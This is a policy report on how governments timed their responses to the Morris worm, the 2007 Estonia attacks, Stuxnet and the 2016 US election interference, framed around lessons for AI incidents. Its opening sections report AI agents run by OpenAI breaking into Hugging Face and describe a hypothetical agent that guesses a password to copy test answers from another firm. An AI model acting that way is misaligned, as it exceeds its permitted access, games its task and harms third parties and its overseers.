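# How states responded to first-of-kind cyber incidents, and what that implies for AI incidents

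## What is a first-of-kind incident, and how is the response timed?

A first-of-kind incident is the first widely known case of a class of attack or failure for which governments had no practised response. In computer security the standard examples are Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and became public in 2010; Russia's interference in the 2016 US election; and NotPetya, which spread out of Ukraine in 2017 and destroyed data at companies around the world. Each time, officials had little precedent for deciding whom to blame, whether to punish anyone and who would repair the defences. AI has since caused incidents too. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

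Dates make such different events easier to compare because they show how many days passed before anyone noticed, before a government named a culprit, and before a rule changed. But the dates mean little without some idea of what happened in each case, and understanding that takes some vocabulary.

### Kinds of attack

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help, whereas a virus, in the narrow sense, needs a person to pass it on, usually unwittingly. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, drew this distinction in its study of the first big worm, but called the program a virus because that was the popular term. The difference matters for timing because a worm can cross a network overnight, while the people who run it are asleep.

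Worms and human intruders often get in through flaws in software. The maker fixes a flaw by issuing a patch, a small correction that each user has to install. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it and even careful users have no patch to install. Flaws remain useful to attackers long after they become widely known. In October 1988, programmers at Berkeley sent out a patch for a hole in a file-transfer program. GAO recounted that in November and December, intruders used the hole to enter the Mitre Corporation, which had patched many of its computers but not the one they used, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was still waiting for another vendor's patch. Intruders can also learn where a flaw is from the published patch, so users need to install it before intruders exploit the flaw.

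Attacks differ in purpose too. Espionage means copying information, ideally without the owner noticing. Sabotage means damaging data or machines, or stopping them from working. In a hack-and-leak operation, the intruder steals private material and publishes it to harm someone. One organisation may do all three. *Russian intelligence ramps up cyber pressure on the West*, published by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that the head of the country's Internal Security Service attributes all three to a single unit of Russian military intelligence. In 2020 the unit's hackers took 350 gigabytes of data from an Estonian ministry. In early 2022 they launched malware meant to make Ukrainian government computers unusable. On the day a victim discovers an intrusion, it may not know which kind of attack is under way.

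AI incidents also differ in whether any person intended the attack. In an AI-enabled incident, people choose to carry out an attack and use AI to do it. An example would be a criminal gang that uses a language model to write persuasive emails to hospital staff, collects the passwords that some of them type in, and locks the patient records for ransom. An AI-originated incident is harm or intrusion by an AI system that no person intended. Suppose a software company leaves an agent to finish a testing task overnight, and the agent works out that the answers are on another firm's server, guesses a password and copies them. Nobody at the company asked for this or knew about it until morning.

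### Why it is hard to say who did it

Technical attribution means using evidence to establish which machines, people or organisation carried out an intrusion. Public attribution means a government or company openly naming who was responsible. The two can be months or years apart, and sometimes public attribution never happens.

Attackers are hard to identify partly because digital evidence can be unreliable. People can copy, alter, invent or delete digital records, as Edwards (2017) points out, and can disguise an attack as an accident or incompetence. Attackers also work through other people's computers, so the address an investigator traces often belongs to another victim. During the 2007 attacks on Estonia, one NATO official thought it easy to track and identify the attackers, while the Finnish security expert Mikko Hyppönen thought it would be difficult to prove the Russian state's responsibility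 (Mail & Guardian, *Russia accused of cyberwar to disable Estonia*, 2007). Both may have been right, because finding the computers used in an attack doesn't show who ordered it.

Once investigators have identified an attacker, a government still has to decide whether to name it publicly. Using evidence that came from spying can expose the spies' methods, and a court may refuse to hear it. Naming a powerful neighbour also carries risks. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* argues that attribution "is what states make of it", rather than a technical problem that is either solvable or not. If so, the date of a public attribution reflects a political decision as much as the end of an investigation, and a long delay does not by itself show that the investigators were slow.

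### The intervals

Seven dates mark out the response to an incident.

| Event | What fixes the date |
|---|---|
| First intrusion | The earliest unauthorised entry that investigators can establish |
| Discovery | Someone recognises that an intrusion has happened |
| Public disclosure | Anyone makes the incident public |
| Public attribution | A government formally states who was responsible |
| First penalty | A government charges, sanctions or expels someone over the incident |
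| Agreed norm | States jointly accept an expectation about such conduct |
| Binding defensive rule | A law or order obliges someone to protect systems better |

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. The time to each event normally runs from the first intrusion. Attribution lag, however, is counted in days from public disclosure to the first formal public attribution by a government, because outsiders don't expect a government to say anything about an incident before it is public. Notification lag is the number of days between when a responsible party discovers an intrusion and when it tells the victim. Notification lag matters most for AI-originated incidents, where the company running the agent may learn of a break-in before the victim does.

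The table omits much of what governments do first, such as setting up an emergency team, publishing a strategy paper or opening a research centre. These steps impose no obligations on anyone, but they were the quickest responses in the two best-known early cases.

### The Morris worm, 1988

At about 8:30 p.m. on 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. He launched it from a machine at MIT to hide its origin, according to the FBI's thirtieth-anniversary account, *The Morris Worm*. The first sites reported trouble at 9 p.m., so discovery took about half an hour. The worm spread through a debugging feature of a mail program and a flaw in a program that looks up users. It also guessed passwords and exploited the trust between local machines that let people on one enter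 another without a password. It destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until the computers became very slow.

Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly comes from an MIT estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines, which someone then applied to the whole network. GAO also cited a Harvard researcher who informally surveyed users and estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

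The technical repair was fast. Programmers at Berkeley had posted patches for both software flaws by late on 3 November, and by the next evening most sites were clean. University experts did most of this work, and government staff played a small part. But coordination was poor. Users did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also blocked the messages explaining how to remove it. Morris asked a friend to send out an anonymous apology with instructions, but few people got it in time.

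The first official response came in mid-November, about two weeks after the release, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). CERT had five people at a centre at Carnegie Mellon University and over 100 specialists on call. It could make recommendations, but GAO wrote that it had "no authority".

The steps that needed official authority took longer, although identifying the culprit had required almost no forensic work. Another friend of Morris called *The New York Times* anonymously and accidentally revealed the initials RTM, which the paper used to identify him. On 23 March 1989, 141 days after the release, prosecutors still had not charged anyone. GAO was unsure that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered the case, since the act did not define "access" and a program that merely slowed a computer down might not count as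 preventing its use. The indictment came later in 1989. In 1990 a jury found Morris guilty, the first conviction under the act, and he was sentenced to a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service. The Internet Activities Board, a technical group, had set a norm of sorts in February 1989 by declaring unauthorised access and disruption unethical, but it addressed users rather than states. No binding defensive rule had followed by June 1989, when GAO was still recommending that the government create a body to oversee security across the Internet.

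Morris's friend told the newspaper that the worm was a harmless experiment and that a programming error had made it spread. If that is true, the case closely resembles an AI-originated incident, because a person released the program on purpose but nobody wanted what it then did.

### Estonia, 2007

The Morris case was easy in one respect, because the culprit lived in the country whose computers had failed. In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and 27 April saw the start of three weeks of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many hijacked computers send a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. The targets included ministries, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks. CFR's *Estonian denial of service incident* classes this as the first time a foreign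 actor threatened a nation's security and political independence primarily through cyber operations. Cost estimates range from $1 million for the largest bank, in CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, to billions of euros for the country, in NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*.

The attack took public websites offline, so discovery and disclosure hardly need to be timed here. Estonian defenders had organised a joint response by 28 April.

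Attribution is much harder to score. On 1 May, four days after the attacks began, Foreign Minister Urmas Paet declared that they came from "specific computers and persons in Russian government agencies", including the president's administration. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that such addresses can be fake, and StratCom COE considers it most likely that the Russian machines were hijacked. On 23 May, NATO's spokesman declined to say where the attacks had come from. In June, the prime minister and justice minister still insisted that the attacks came from Kremlin addresses, as The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM, justice minister insist that cyber attacks came from Kremlin computers* (2007) reported. But Route Fifty's *The fourth dimension* (2007) quotes Defence Minister Jaak Aaviksoo telling a Washington audience later that year that Estonia had, for the moment, "no solid evidence" on which to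 blame anyone.

The attribution lag is four days if Paet's declaration counts as an attribution. If it doesn't, Estonia never formally attributed the 2007 attacks. Estonia's later practice favours the second reading. In 2024 it formally blamed Russian military intelligence for the 2020 intrusions, and Postimees' *Estonia names Russia's military intelligence in first-ever attribution of cyberattacks* described this as the first time the country had attributed an attack on the state. By that standard, Paet's declaration was only an accusation about where traffic came from. The 2024 attribution came about four years after the intrusions.

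The penalties were light. Estonia charged one student in January 2008, for an attack on a political party's website, and won a conviction. Russia refused to help with the investigation, and Estonia's allies took no collective action against any state. Article V of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but Aaviksoo said in May 2007 that no NATO defence minister would define a cyberattack as a clear military action. Geller, in *The global struggle to prevent cyberwar*, asks whom the allies would have targeted in a counter-offensive, and nobody in 2007 had a defensible answer.

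Institutions moved faster than that. On 14 June 2007, 48 days after the attacks began, NATO's defence ministers agreed that protecting information systems needed urgent work, according to NATO (2007). The Estonian cabinet approved an action plan on 5 July, according to RIA's *Cabinet Approves Action Plan to Fight Cyber-attacks* (2007). NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in January 2008. On 14 May 2008, 383 days after the attacks began, Estonia and six other countries founded the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, which later sponsored the Tallinn Manual, a scholars' guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. NATO accredited the centre that October. According to Defense News' *Cyber ambiguity* (2018), NATO first said that a cyberattack could trigger collective defence in 2014, seven years after the attacks on Estonia.

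The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia probably sped up the creation of NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, which was already planned. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004 and a NATO command had approved the concept in 2006, according to the CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. The centre calls the attacks a "wake-up call" for the other members.

### Limits of a handful of cases

The same doubt applies to any before-and-after comparison. A focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda, often leads to reform by reviving an existing plan. The time between the event and the reform therefore cannot separate the effect of the event from the effect of the plan.

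This report compares very few cases, all chosen because they are famous. Incidents become famous partly because of the damage they do and partly because governments react publicly, so the comparison leaves out incidents that officials settled quietly or never noticed. This probably makes governments look more responsive than they are, though it could make them look less responsive if they settled the quiet incidents quickly.

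Secret responses leave a bigger gap in the record. If an intelligence service retaliated for an attack and told no one, no penalty would appear. Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) also note in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* that states disclose too little about their own conduct for anyone to measure whether they follow the norms they endorse. The date when states agreed on a text is easy to find, but it may not mark any change in their behaviour.

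Some responses never came, so their intervals have no end date, as with Estonia, which has no date for a penalty against a state. Leaving such cases out of an average makes responses look faster than they were. A faster response is also not always better. Edwards uses a formal model to show that tolerating an attack can be the rational choice, and the accusation made after four days in May 2007 did not hold up through the year. There are too few cases to read anything into a difference between 90 and 120 days, though one between two weeks and seven years is meaningful.

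The cases are also not independent of one another. DARPA intended CERT as a prototype for similar teams elsewhere. When the attacks on Estonia began in 2007, Estonia's own emergency response team was at work within a day, with help from others around Europe.

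## What happened after Stuxnet?

The attackers in Estonia overloaded websites, which worked again once the traffic stopped. By November 2007 someone had released a program that could break machinery. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes it as the oldest known version of Stuxnet and traces its development to November 2005. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An unidentified person sent a copy to a shared virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* by the control-systems consultant Langner (2013).

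### How software broke the centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins a rotor so fast that heavier and lighter forms of uranium separate inside it. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that broke often, so the plant ran thousands of them in groups of 164, called cascades, and kept replacing the ones that failed. Small industrial computers called controllers set the motor speeds and worked the valves. The controllers had no Internet connection, so the attackers got the program in mainly on USB sticks.

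Stuxnet exploited a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons, which let it run without a click when someone viewed the files on an infected USB stick. It then copied itself across the local network until it reached a computer that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains how it used that computer to change the controllers' instructions and hide the change.

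The altered instructions did the physical damage. The 2007 version closed valves to build up gas pressure and strain the rotors. Later versions changed the rotor speed instead. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one such sequence. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet drove the motors from about 1,064 turns a second towards 1,410, a speed at which an aluminium IR-1 rotor would probably fly apart. It then restored normal operation and waited about 27 days before slowing the motors for 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle began again. Fifteen minutes may have been too short to reach 1,410 turns a second, but the rotors could also have broken while accelerating, as they passed through a speed at which they vibrate violently.

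The operators saw nothing wrong during the attack because Stuxnet had recorded signals during normal operation and replayed them to the control room. One of the planners told Sanger that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence (*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, 2012).

Lindsay's 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* describes Stuxnet as the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across international boundaries. Specialists were less surprised than the public. Segal points out in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* that engineers had already produced such effects under controlled conditions, and Lewis's *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012) dates cyberattacks by militaries to the 1990s.

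### How much damage it did

Stuxnet's code is good evidence of what the attackers wanted to break, but weaker evidence of the damage they did. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues derived that figure from the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant regularly. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, and it replaced about 1,000 machines around that time. Roughly a tenth of the centrifuges failed every year anyway, so losing that many within months was unusual but could have had an ordinary cause, such as a bad batch of parts. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor drives that Stuxnet was written to target.

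The officials who spoke to Sanger also described a loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but out of 5,000 then spinning. They dated it to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm became public. The two accounts could describe separate losses. If they describe the same one, the inspectors' reports are the better guide to its date, because the inspectors wrote them at the time, while the officials were anonymously recalling a secret success.

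Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five years or more, while internal Obama administration estimates were 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to a Cato Institute commentary, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the period of the supposed damage. The commentary also quotes Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

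Rising output doesn't rule out a delay, because output might have risen faster without the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka conceding this. Iran's limited supply of centrifuge materials is a better argument for some delay. The Iran Times reported an estimate by Albright's institute that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. Iran had deployed 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 to routine breakage, so losing another 1,000 to the attack would have used up between a fifth and a half of what remained. A delay of some months to the plant's expansion seems plausible, but the public data don't support a delay of several years.

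Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet was of "net benefit" to Iran if its government wanted a bomb, because Iran guarded its plants better afterwards while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback. The point about security is convincing, but the point about foreign beliefs is doubtful, since foreign governments were still tightening sanctions on Iran in 2013.

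### Discovery and repair

On 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who worked for VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting (Zetter 2011, *Wired*). Lindsay dates the firm's public post on a security forum to 12 July, which is the disclosure date used here. Most other dates below come from Symantec and ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems.

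| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2010 | Microsoft publishes a warning and workarounds | 4 |
| 20 July 2010 | ICS-CERT issues its first advisory | 8 |
| 22 July 2010 | Date of Siemens's security update | 10 |
| 2 August 2010 | Microsoft patches the shortcut flaw | 21 |
| 6 August 2010 | Symantec reports that Stuxnet can alter controllers | 25 |
| 14 September 2010 | Microsoft patches a second flaw, in its printing software | 64 |
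| 23 November 2010 | An Iranian official blames "Westerners" | 134 |
| 1 June 2012 | *The New York Times* reports a US and Israeli operation | 690 |

The companies moved quickly once they knew about the worm. Verisign, which vouches for the digital signatures on software, revoked the two certificates that the attackers had stolen to make Stuxnet look legitimate. Microsoft released its August patch outside its usual schedule. Siemens pointed customers to a clean-up tool.

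ICS-CERT's *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software* (2010) confirmed that Stuxnet interacted with Siemens software but said its full capabilities and intent were "not yet known". In Control Global's *Malware Hits Siemens Software*, a critic complained that US-CERT, the government's general response team, was treating a control-system problem as a Microsoft problem. By 2 August, when ICS-CERT published *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software (Update C)*, Siemens had counted four infected customers, none of whom had lost production. ICS-CERT still advised plant owners to consult their suppliers and test the fixes before installing them, because a change to a control system can itself stop a plant.

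The repairs look slower when measured from the first known publication or use of the flaws. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched, and two of them were still open in late September 2010, according to ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*. A security magazine had published details of the printing flaw in April 2009, 17 months before the patch. Another malicious program had been using the shortcut flaw since at least November 2008.

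Langner, one of the first analysts to work out what Stuxnet did, thought the standard advice that followed didn't address the main problem. Experts told plant owners to keep control systems off the Internet, run antivirus software and install patches. Natanz was already off the Internet, and a patch doesn't change the fact that a controller can spin a fragile rotor until it breaks.

By 29 September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these logs to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The worm probably spread from these organisations to others through business partners. This differs from the account officials gave Sanger, which was that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer.

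According to Sanger, President Obama let the operation continue after Stuxnet was exposed. He had asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him that it was unclear how much the Iranians knew and that the worm was still causing havoc. At least two newer versions hit the plant in the weeks after his decision.

### Why nobody brought a case

The forensic investigators reached no public conclusion about who had written Stuxnet. *The New York Times* named the United States and Israel on 1 June 2012, citing anonymous current and former American, European and Israeli officials. *The Washington Post* then published its own report that the two countries had written it together, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) recorded. Neither government has formally acknowledged the attack.

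Iran came closest to officially attributing Stuxnet. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier. He named no state, so his statement, like the Estonian foreign minister's accusation in 2007, falls short of a formal finding. The attribution lag for Stuxnet therefore has no end date.

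Iran could have complained that Stuxnet was a use of force, as the Tallinn Manual later classed it. We can only infer why Iran brought no formal case, but its own statements made one awkward because they denied or minimized the damage. Iran first denied that the worm had hit its enrichment facilities. Salehi then claimed that vigilance had prevented any harm, and President Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

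Proving its case would have been another obstacle, because Iran would have had to show outsiders the infected controllers. Albright and colleagues reported that Iran had never let the IAEA examine the plant's control equipment closely. Siemens had stopped selling Iran controllers after learning where they probably went, so any newer ones would have been smuggled. A Cato Institute chapter on a hypothetical Iranian cyberattack similarly argues that it is hard to imagine any state letting neutral inspectors into the systems that hackers have struck.

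Other governments had their own reasons to stay quiet. Many opposed Iran's nuclear programme, and the likely alternative, an Israeli strike, was worse. Sanger reported that Washington had brought Israel into the operation partly to dissuade it from bombing Natanz. Infections outside Iran had done little visible harm, so few states had a grievance. Langner counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes, and some of them presumably did not want a rule that would also bind them. Russia did speak out, however. In January 2011 its ambassador to NATO claimed that Stuxnet could have caused "another Chernobyl", as WeLiveSecurity's *Another Stuxnet Resources Update* (2011) noted.

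### Whether Iran retaliated

In 2012 attackers wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and did similar damage at the Qatari gas company RasGas. Between late 2011 and 2013 others launched denial-of-service attacks on large American banks, at times locking customers out for hours. US officials linked the attacks to Iran, which denied responsibility. According to the Cato Institute's commentary, Stuxnet "motivated" Iran to launch them.

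The timing is consistent with an Iranian response to Stuxnet, since Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, the year after the worm became public. But in June 2012 Sanger found "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back, and by then Iran had other grievances, including tightening sanctions. An internal US National Security Agency briefing from April 2013, later published by The Intercept, did describe the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. It also mentioned a destructive attack on Iran's oil industry in April 2012, four months before the one on Aramco. The attack on the oil industry is a simpler model for the Aramco attack than Stuxnet is, and Saudi Arabia had no known part in Stuxnet.

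Iran's denials would also have weakened any deterrent effect, because retaliation deters only if the other side knows who is retaliating and why. The bank attacks were probably a response to Western pressure as a whole, including Stuxnet. The case that Stuxnet caused the Aramco attack is weaker.

### Secrecy and restraint

Obama had repeatedly told aides he worried that if the United States acknowledged using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use that to justify their own attacks. His administration was also a leading advocate of rules for cyberspace. In May 2011, while the secret programme continued, the White House published an *International Strategy for Cyberspace* that called for shared norms of state behaviour.

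Secrecy let the United States avoid setting an official precedent, but after June 2012 foreign governments could treat the newspaper reports as one. Secrecy also prevented the United States from defending whatever limits it had observed. Stuxnet altered only controllers that matched a particular configuration, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. American diplomats could not cite these precautions as a minimum standard without admitting authorship. When they asked other states to spare infrastructure, they could not explain why Natanz had been a legitimate target. This probably made their proposals less credible, though openly defending the attack could have encouraged imitators, as Obama feared.

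Analysts disagreed about how easily others could copy Stuxnet. Langner argued that its tactics were generic, that copying them did not take a nation-state's resources, and that attacks on other industrial plants would "almost definitely" follow. Lindsay concluded instead that the complexity of such weapons slightly strengthens states that are already strong. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton likewise found that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks. If Lindsay and Slayton are right, the difficulty of such attacks may have restrained other states more than any norm did.

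## What happened after the 2016 US election interference?

The US government has never acknowledged a part in Stuxnet, but in 2016 it was the target and had to decide how openly to accuse Russia of interfering in its presidential election. It named Russia 115 days after the first news report of the interference and imposed a penalty 83 days after that.

### Three operations

The best-known operation was a hack-and-leak against the Democratic Party. In 2015 hackers working for Russian intelligence entered the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). A separate team from Russian military intelligence, the GRU, followed in spring 2016. The GRU published stolen documents through a website called DCLeaks and an invented lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0, and passed others to WikiLeaks. On 22 July, three days before the party's convention, WikiLeaks posted about 20,000 DNC emails. Some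 showed staff favouring Hillary Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders, and the party's chair resigned. In October WikiLeaks began releasing the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. They ran pages for causes on the left and the right, bought advertisements and organised in-person rallies from Russia. Facebook later estimated that 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts on its site.

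GRU hackers also probed the computers that US states use to run elections. They stole data on about 500,000 voters in Illinois, according to a later US indictment. Nobody has found evidence that they changed any votes.

### From the first warning to the first penalty

In September 2015 an FBI agent called the DNC to say hackers linked to the Russian government had compromised at least one of its computers. The call went to the help desk, according to a *New York Times* account that emptywheel (2016) quotes, and the contractor who dealt with it said afterwards that the agent had not properly identified himself. The FBI approached DNC staff many more times, but the party removed the intruders only in June 2016, with help from the security company CrowdStrike.

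The DNC then took the story to *The Washington Post*, which reported the intrusion on 14 June. The same day, CrowdStrike became the first company to publicly attribute it, blaming two groups tied to Russian intelligence.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2016 | The intrusion becomes public and CrowdStrike blames Russia | 0 |
| 22 July 2016 | WikiLeaks posts the DNC emails | 38 |
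| 5 September 2016 | President Obama confronts President Putin in private | 83 |
| 22 September 2016 | Two senior Democrats in Congress blame Russian intelligence | 100 |
| 7 October 2016 | The US government formally blames Russia | 115 |
| 8 November 2016 | Election day | 147 |
| 29 December 2016 | Sanctions and expulsions | 198 |
| 6 January 2017 | Election systems become "critical infrastructure" | 206 |
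| 16 February 2018 | Indictment of the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians | 612 |
| 13 July 2018 | Indictment of 12 GRU officers | 759 |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020), whose third volume reconstructs the government's decisions from interviews, found that most senior officials learned of the intrusion into the Democratic National Committee from the newspaper. Officials thought the theft was ordinary espionage, which foreign services had carried out against earlier campaigns, and Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, left it to the FBI. Guccifer 2.0 began publishing documents the day after the news report, but in mid-July officials still generally did not think that Russia was trying to influence the election. Russia had leaked a private call between two American diplomats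 in 2014, but hardly anyone connected the two cases until John Brennan, the CIA director, brought the White House new intelligence in late July.

The attribution lag is 115 days if it ends with the executive branch's statement on 7 October. The Senate Intelligence Committee counts Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff's statement of 22 September as the first government attribution, which would make the lag 100 days. But Feinstein and Schiff were members of Congress from one party and could not speak for the government as a whole.

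The October statement also covered only part of what Russia had done. The Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the thefts (DHS and ODNI, 2016). They made the weaker claim that the leaks were "consistent with" Russian methods, and they declined to blame the Russian government for the probing of state systems. They did not mention the Internet Research Agency.

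The statement came out at about 3:30 p.m. Half an hour later, *The Washington Post* published a recording of Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, boasting about groping women, and half an hour after that WikiLeaks released the first Podesta emails. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, had expected the accusation to lead the news, but the public reaction was muted.

On 29 December Obama imposed sanctions on nine targets: the GRU, the Russian security service FSB, three companies and four GRU officers. The State Department expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian compounds, though it formally justified the expulsions as a response to Russia's harassment of American diplomats. The same day, the government released a technical report on the hackers' methods, according to the *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016). It was the first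 such report to name a country.

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference, obtained the indictments. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the main effect of the indictments was to make evidence public, including the names and ranks of individual officers.

### Why officials waited

Obama's advisers discussed the new intelligence in an unusually small group, which excluded the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury until early September. It excluded Daniel until after the election, although his staff had been drawing up possible responses since June. In late August Susan Rice, the national security adviser, learned that the list of responses was circulating widely, and the White House told Daniel's team to concentrate on defence. The secrecy was meant to protect sensitive intelligence, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that it also made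 complex responses harder to prepare.

The Obama administration feared that accusing Russia might look like help for Clinton. Obama was campaigning for her almost daily, while Trump was telling his supporters that the election was rigged. A public warning might also make voters distrust the result. So the administration asked the leaders of both parties in Congress for a joint statement.

Some congressional leaders resisted the idea of a letter at a briefing on 8 September 2016. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, telling officials at the briefing to be careful that they weren't being used. Senator Richard Burr, a Republican who also attended, remembered McConnell asking whether a letter would add to the doubts Russia wanted to spread. The leaders finally sent a letter to state election officials on 28 September. It warned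 of "malefactors" but did not mention Russia.

Officials also feared provoking an attack on the election itself. They did not know how far the hackers had got into state systems, and Monaco worried that someone might alter voter registrations and cause chaos at polling stations. Rice did not want to "poke the hornet's nest". The administration therefore delivered at least five private warnings to Moscow, including Obama's to Putin at a summit in China, and held back penalties in case Russia did more.

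Many states distrusted federal offers of help. On 15 August Johnson suggested to state officials that he might designate election systems as critical infrastructure, a category that already covered power grids and banks and gave their operators priority for federal assistance. Several objected that this would be a federal intrusion on a state function, and Johnson shelved the idea. He offered similar services without the designation, and by 10 October, 29 days before the election, 33 states had asked for them. Scanning a state's systems and fixing the flaws took at least three weeks.

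A 2015 executive order allowed sanctions for malicious hacking, but Obama had to amend it to cover election interference. The agencies had lists of Russians ready to sanction but could not connect any of them to the 2016 interference. Officials also disagreed over whether WikiLeaks was a news outlet or a hostile organisation.

Uncertainty about the evidence also played a part and may have been greater than the October statement suggested. Pentchoukov (2025) reported in *FBI and NSA Had Low Confidence That Russia Leaked DNC Emails* that the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) dissented during the campaign from an assessment that Russia was behind the leak. The article appeared in a partisan outlet, but the dissent would explain why the October statement was firmer about the theft than about the leak.

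### Whether the caution was reasonable

Rice and her colleagues told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they had been right to be careful. By Rice's account, officials saw no new thefts or forged documents between the warnings and the election, and Russia already had the Podesta emails. Avril Haines, Obama's deputy national security adviser, thought the warning to Putin had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote. The outcome they feared most did not happen, and they had much less information than investigators had later.

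But nobody knows whether Putin ever intended to alter votes, so the warnings may have deterred nothing. Other Russian activity continued. In October, GRU hackers looked for weaknesses in county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida, and days before the vote they sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials and organisations in Florida. The Internet Research Agency kept posting throughout.

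Five Republican senators on the committee called the response "inept" and asked why the administration had not prepared penalties in the summer. This criticism is harder to answer, because fear of provoking Russia before the election explains why Obama imposed no sanctions in October, but not why he needed another 51 days after the vote. The agencies spent some of that time protecting their own interests. The State Department, for example, expected Russia to expel American diplomats in return, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not want to name their Russian counterparts in a sanctions order. Secretary of State John Kerry told the committee that he did not fully understand the delay.

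Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, put more of the blame on the secrecy and on Republican leaders' refusal to acknowledge the interference. He argued that an earlier warning could have changed how the press covered the leaked emails. That is plausible, since by 7 October reporters had been writing about the DNC's emails for 11 weeks without an official statement of where they came from.

### The effect on voters

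The best measurement of the interference's effects comes from a study of Twitter by Gregory Eady and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They surveyed about 1,500 American users several times during the 2016 campaign and compared each user's exposure to Russian accounts with later changes in attitudes and voting plans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who mostly did not need persuading. Users also saw far more posts from American politicians and news outlets than from Russian accounts.

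This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung many people. But a survey of 1,500 people could not detect a small effect, and a small effect might have been enough, because Trump won by fewer than 80,000 votes across three decisive states. The study also did not cover Facebook or the leaked emails.

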